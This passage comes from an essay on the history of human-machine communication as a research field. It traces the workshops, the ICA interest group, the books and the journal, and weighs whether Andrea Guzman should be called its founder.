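That is better evidence of blurring than Guzman had, but it only shows how people talk about AI. Someone can compare AI to a teacher without thinking it has a teacher's feelings. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 9 of 22 participants sometimes called a chatbot "she" or "he", but all nine also called it "it".

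Cheng and colleagues also found that the metaphors and the attitudes implicit in them accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in willingness to adopt it. Mays and Novozhilova (2026), in *AI humanizers, pragmatists, skeptics*, sorted 601 people by the traits they wanted AI to have, such as empathy or reasoning ability, and found that these preferences helped predict their enthusiasm for AI in different roles. Both results fit Guzman's view that people's ideas about machines affect how they deal with them. But the results are correlations, and the metaphors and attitudes left most of the variation in trust and adoption unexplained.

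Researchers call the reasoning Nicki gave for trusting Siri the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people expect a machine to be more objective than a person. *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing it. Participants recognised whether a source was human or AI but did not consistently prefer either one. The source made a difference only among those who relied heavily on the heuristic. That would support Guzman's emphasis on what each person believes about machines, although the finding comes from a follow-up analysis, not the main test.

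## Building the field, and whether "founder" is the right word

### From a workshop to a yearly meeting

Communication scholars held their first full conference on HMC in Fukuoka, Japan, in June 2016, as a one-day post-conference linked to the annual conference of the International Communication Association (ICA). In the preface to her 2018 volume, Guzman traces the idea to late 2014. While working on her dissertation, she had noticed that researchers interested in talking machines had few chances to exchange ideas, and she thought the easiest remedy was to bring them together in person. She asked Steve Jones, her doctoral adviser, about proposing a workshop for the next ICA conference, and she drafted the proposal. David Gunkel became the third chair.

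The workshop took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in May 2015, a few hours after Guzman submitted her dissertation to her committee. Several dozen people came, many of whom worked on related subjects and wanted to meet others who did. They agreed to hold something more formal the following year. Guzman, by then an assistant professor at NIU, started the planning with Gunkel and Jones, and the three recruited Autumn and Chad Edwards of Western Michigan University. The Edwardses had already founded a research group, the Communication and Social Robotics Labs, with Patric Spence, then at the University of Kentucky, who became the sixth organiser.

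Their call for papers, *CFP for ICA Post-Conference on Communicating with Machines*, set a deadline of 15 December 2015. The meeting in Fukuoka had 22 papers and posters, and Leopoldina Fortunati of the University of Udine gave the keynote on feminism, labour and the mechanisation of everyday life.

Other people led the next two meetings. The Edwardses ran the one in San Diego in May 2017, and Autumn Edwards received the submissions. SSSMC's *CFP* (2016), the call as posted by a society for mobile communication research, lists nine organisers: the six from Fukuoka, Seth Lewis, Austin Lee and Jake Liang. Spence led the third meeting, in Prague in May 2018, which drew almost three times as many submissions as Fukuoka. ISPR's *Call* (2021), from a society that studies people's sense of presence in technology, announced the sixth annual pre-conference for Paris in May 2022.

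According to the San Diego call, HMC encompassed human-computer interaction and human-robot interaction. This was a large claim for a group that had held one conference, since both are older fields with conferences of their own. In her 2018 introduction, Guzman argued that HMC was an umbrella for the parts of these fields that concern communication, and not a competitor to either.

### The interest group

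In late 2018, Guzman asked ICA members in *Support Needed for Formation of ICA Human-Machine Communication Interest Group* to sign a petition by 20 December. Any member who had paid the year's dues could sign. She wrote that the group would give researchers "an institutional space" and a network, and would be open to all methods and career stages.

ICA officially recognised the group in 2019, as Richards, Spence and Edwards report in *Human-Machine Communication Scholarship Trends* (2022). Its call for the 2020 conference had a deadline of 1 November 2019, so the group was active by that autumn. Guzman was its first chair, according to Abbey's, and Chad Edwards its first vice-chair.

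An interest group runs its own competition for places at the ICA conference. Before 2019, someone with a paper on how people talk to Alexa had to submit it to another part of ICA, where reviewers might not have read anything on the subject, but now specialists could judge it. ISPR's *Call* for the 2020 conference invited full papers, posters and summaries of unfinished work, and announced prizes for the best paper, student paper and poster. Such prizes and conference slots matter to doctoral students, who need something to show a hiring committee. The group's chair also sits on ICA's board, but only the chairs of full divisions can vote.

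Interest groups can become divisions. ICA Mobile Communication Interest Group's *Bylaws* (2020), for example, provide for an automatic name change when that happens. ISPR's *Call* for the 2025 conference still called the HMC group an interest group. ISPR's *Call* (2026) for the 2027 conference in Glasgow has "Interest Group" in the heading but "Division" twice in the text below it. Most likely, ICA promoted the group recently and somebody reused an old heading, but a call for papers is weak evidence of a change in status.

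The same call shows that the group's subject has broadened. In 2019 the group asked for research on people who engage directly with a technology as a communicator, rather than use it to reach other people. The 2026 text covers communication "with, through, around, and in relation to machines". This includes much of what Guzman left to other researchers when she originally distinguished talking with a machine from talking through one.

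The group has become stricter about which papers it accepts. Authors must now show what is communicative about the AI system or robot they studied, and the organisers may reject a paper without review if it deals only with whether people adopt a product or find it easy to use. In 2015 the group struggled to find enough people who studied machines as communicators. Now that communication scholars of almost every kind study AI, it has to explain why a paper on AI belongs there and not in the division for journalism or health.

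### Two edited books

*Human-Machine Communication*, which Guzman edited for Peter Lang, came out in late 2018, while the petition was open. It contains her introduction and 12 chapters. Most of the book developed from papers presented at the Fukuoka meeting or submitted to it, and all six Fukuoka organisers except Jones wrote for it.

The methods vary a good deal. Autumn Edwards examines which two people pair together when given a human, a chimpanzee and a robot. Another chapter reports an experiment on whether students feel more nervous about giving a speech when they expect a robot to evaluate it. Leslie Fritz analyses how two home robots, Jibo and Buddy, were marketed as something between a child and a product, and Gunkel asks who is responsible for what a creative machine makes. Most of the chapters concern robots, and none is devoted to Guzman's own subjects, voice assistants and news-writing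 software, so she was clearly not choosing work to match her own.

Guzman advised reading the book from cover to cover, because people who read only the chapters on their own method would maintain the divisions that had held the subject back. The advice was reasonable, but few academics read edited volumes that way.

Guzman then co-edited *The SAGE Handbook of Human-Machine Communication* (2023) with Rhonda McEwen and Jones. McEwen had experience with machines that help people communicate, having studied how students with complex communication needs and their teachers use technology that responds to eye movements. Unlike a conference volume, a handbook gives newcomers a reference work on the whole area, and publishers usually commission one only when they expect demand from libraries and courses.

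### The journal

The journal *Human-Machine Communication* had separate founders. Autumn Edwards was its founding editor-in-chief, according to Western Michigan University. The Communication and Social Robotics Labs publish the journal with support from the University of Central Florida, where Spence now works. Spence and Chad Edwards are associate editors.

Guzman had a smaller part in the journal *Human-Machine Communication*. Its *Volume 1 (2020) Inaugural Volume* (2020) has seven articles, including her study of ontological boundaries. Its *Volume 4, 2022* (2022) lists her as one of 37 members of the editorial board, along with Gunkel, Jones, Lewis and McEwen. She was therefore an early contributor and an adviser, but not one of the editors.

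The journal is open access, and its 2023 CiteScore, a measure of how often scholars cite a journal's recent articles, placed it in the 97th percentile. It published two volumes in 2025 and two in 2026. Human-Machine Communication's *Volume 11 (2025) Generative AI* (2025) has 11 articles on generative AI, including a comparison of students' views of ChatGPT in China, Italy, Kenya, Uruguay and the United States and a study of how religious leaders work with it. Human-Machine Communication's *Volume 12 (2026)* (2026) ranges from the environmental side of communicative machines to a robot built into a car's dashboard. The next volume, on the journal's home page, Human-Machine Communication (2026), includes an experiment testing whether ten questions could make people feel close to a chatbot.

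The editors have grown more ambitious for the field. In *The epistemic power of human–machine communication*, Etzrodt and Edwards (2026) describe HMC as a "seismograph" for changes in how people understand knowledge, agency and meaning. That is a philosophical programme, but much of the journal's research still examines how particular people respond to particular machines.

### How much the field has grown

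To measure the field's growth, Richards and his co-authors went through 9,497 articles that 28 communication journals published from 2011 to 2021 and counted 132 as HMC, or 1.39%. Only 23 of these appeared from 2011 to 2017, followed by 14 in 2018, 12 in 2019, 26 in 2020 and 57 in 2021.

The new journal published 25 of the 83 articles from 2020 and 2021. Without those, the total would still have been 58, more than double the 26 from 2018 and 2019. Richards and colleagues think the interest group and the journal probably caused much of the growth. The group and the journal may have sped it up, but the number of articles had already tripled in 2018, before either existed. Amazon had released Alexa in 2014, so by 2018 scholars had devices to study, and they had been meeting to discuss them for three years.

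The count included only articles that presented themselves as dealing with HMC in their title, abstract or keywords, so some of the increase may come from scholars who adopted the name for work they were already doing. Two of the three people who did the counting, Spence and Chad Edwards, also helped to build the field and edit the journal that published the results. The counts are easy enough to check, but their description of the field's future as "promising" is hardly neutral.

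The study also left out journals not specifically about communication, such as *Computers in Human Behavior*, where Guzman published her research on source orientation. A wider search by Heidi Makady and Fanjue Liu, doctoral students at the University of Florida, found much more research. They examined 444 peer-reviewed studies from about the same period, according to the University of Florida's *Societal Issues and User Experience and Engagement*. Communication journals evidently published only a small part of the research on communicating with machines.

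Guzman's methods are unusual in the field she helped to organise. Experiments made up 40% of the 132 articles, and purely qualitative studies, such as her interviews, only 12%. The most common subjects were virtual and augmented reality, with about a quarter of the articles, followed by robots, rather than voice assistants or news software. The field has since moved gradually away from robots. University of Florida's *New study reviews 25 years of research to map the intellectual trajectory* (2026) describes a review of work from 2000 to 2024 that found this shift and identified nine clusters of research.

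### Whether "founder" fits

If "founder" means the person who had the idea or coined the name, Guzman was not the founder. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman published *Plans and Situated Actions: The Problem of Human-Machine Communication* in 1987, when Guzman was a child or not much older. Suchman had watched people struggle with a photocopier whose computerised help system could detect only a few of their actions. Suchman and Thimm's *There is no such thing as a machine that acts outside of relations* (2024), published in the field's own journal, says in its abstract that Suchman "opened up a new domain of scientific interest in humans and technology". Guzman does not claim otherwise. She wrote in 2018 that many of her colleagues had been studying parts of the subject for years before they met. She also said that Jones and Gunkel had been urging communication scholars to pay attention to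 machines before she organised anything.

But Suchman did not set up a research area within the discipline of communication, and the case that Guzman did is much stronger. Kim, Etzrodt and colleagues (2024), in *Communicating with Machines*, date HMC as a formal field to the late 2010s, when she was most active. She proposed the 2015 workshop, started the planning for Fukuoka, edited the first book to come out of the meetings, circulated the petition and became the first chair. Her research agenda with Lewis gave the new area a list of questions. It was the second most cited of the 132 articles that Richards and colleagues reviewed, with 78 citations against 79 for the first.

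Her colleagues also have strong claims to be called founders. Jones and Gunkel chaired the workshop with her, and both held senior positions while she was still a student. The Edwardses and Spence had a working research group before they joined, led the second and third meetings, and created the journal. Western Michigan University calls Autumn Edwards "instrumental in the development of the subfield", much as Guzman's hosts describe her. To decide which articles counted as HMC, Richards and colleagues used a definition from Guzman's 2018 introduction and one that Autumn and Chad Edwards had published in 2017.

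Most information about the field's earliest stage comes from Guzman's preface. For the field's history, Kim and colleagues refer readers to her 2018 introduction and to Spence's 2019 introduction to a journal issue, so organisers wrote both of the standard accounts. Guzman's account is credible because she gives her colleagues so much credit, and the call for the San Diego meeting confirms who organised it. But her account of who first suggested what still relies on her own memory.

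It is also hard to say how much would have been different without her. Siri and Alexa were already on sale, the Michigan group was already doing experiments with robots, and several dozen people turned up to the first workshop she advertised. Someone else would probably have organised them before long. But they might have focused mainly on robots, which were the Edwardses' main interest and the subject of most of the 2018 book, and Siri and news-writing software might not have had an equal place from the start.

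The institutions that describe her career avoid the word "founder". IPIE and ZeMKI both use the phrase "fundamental in formalizing", and ZeMKI has also called her "integral in establishing" HMC as a recognised subfield. In her preface she describes herself and her colleagues as "organizers of HMC events and facilitators of this group". It would be fair to call her a co-founder of the organised research area, since her claim is as strong as anyone's and stronger than most, but calling her "the founder" would give her sole credit for work that at least six people did together.
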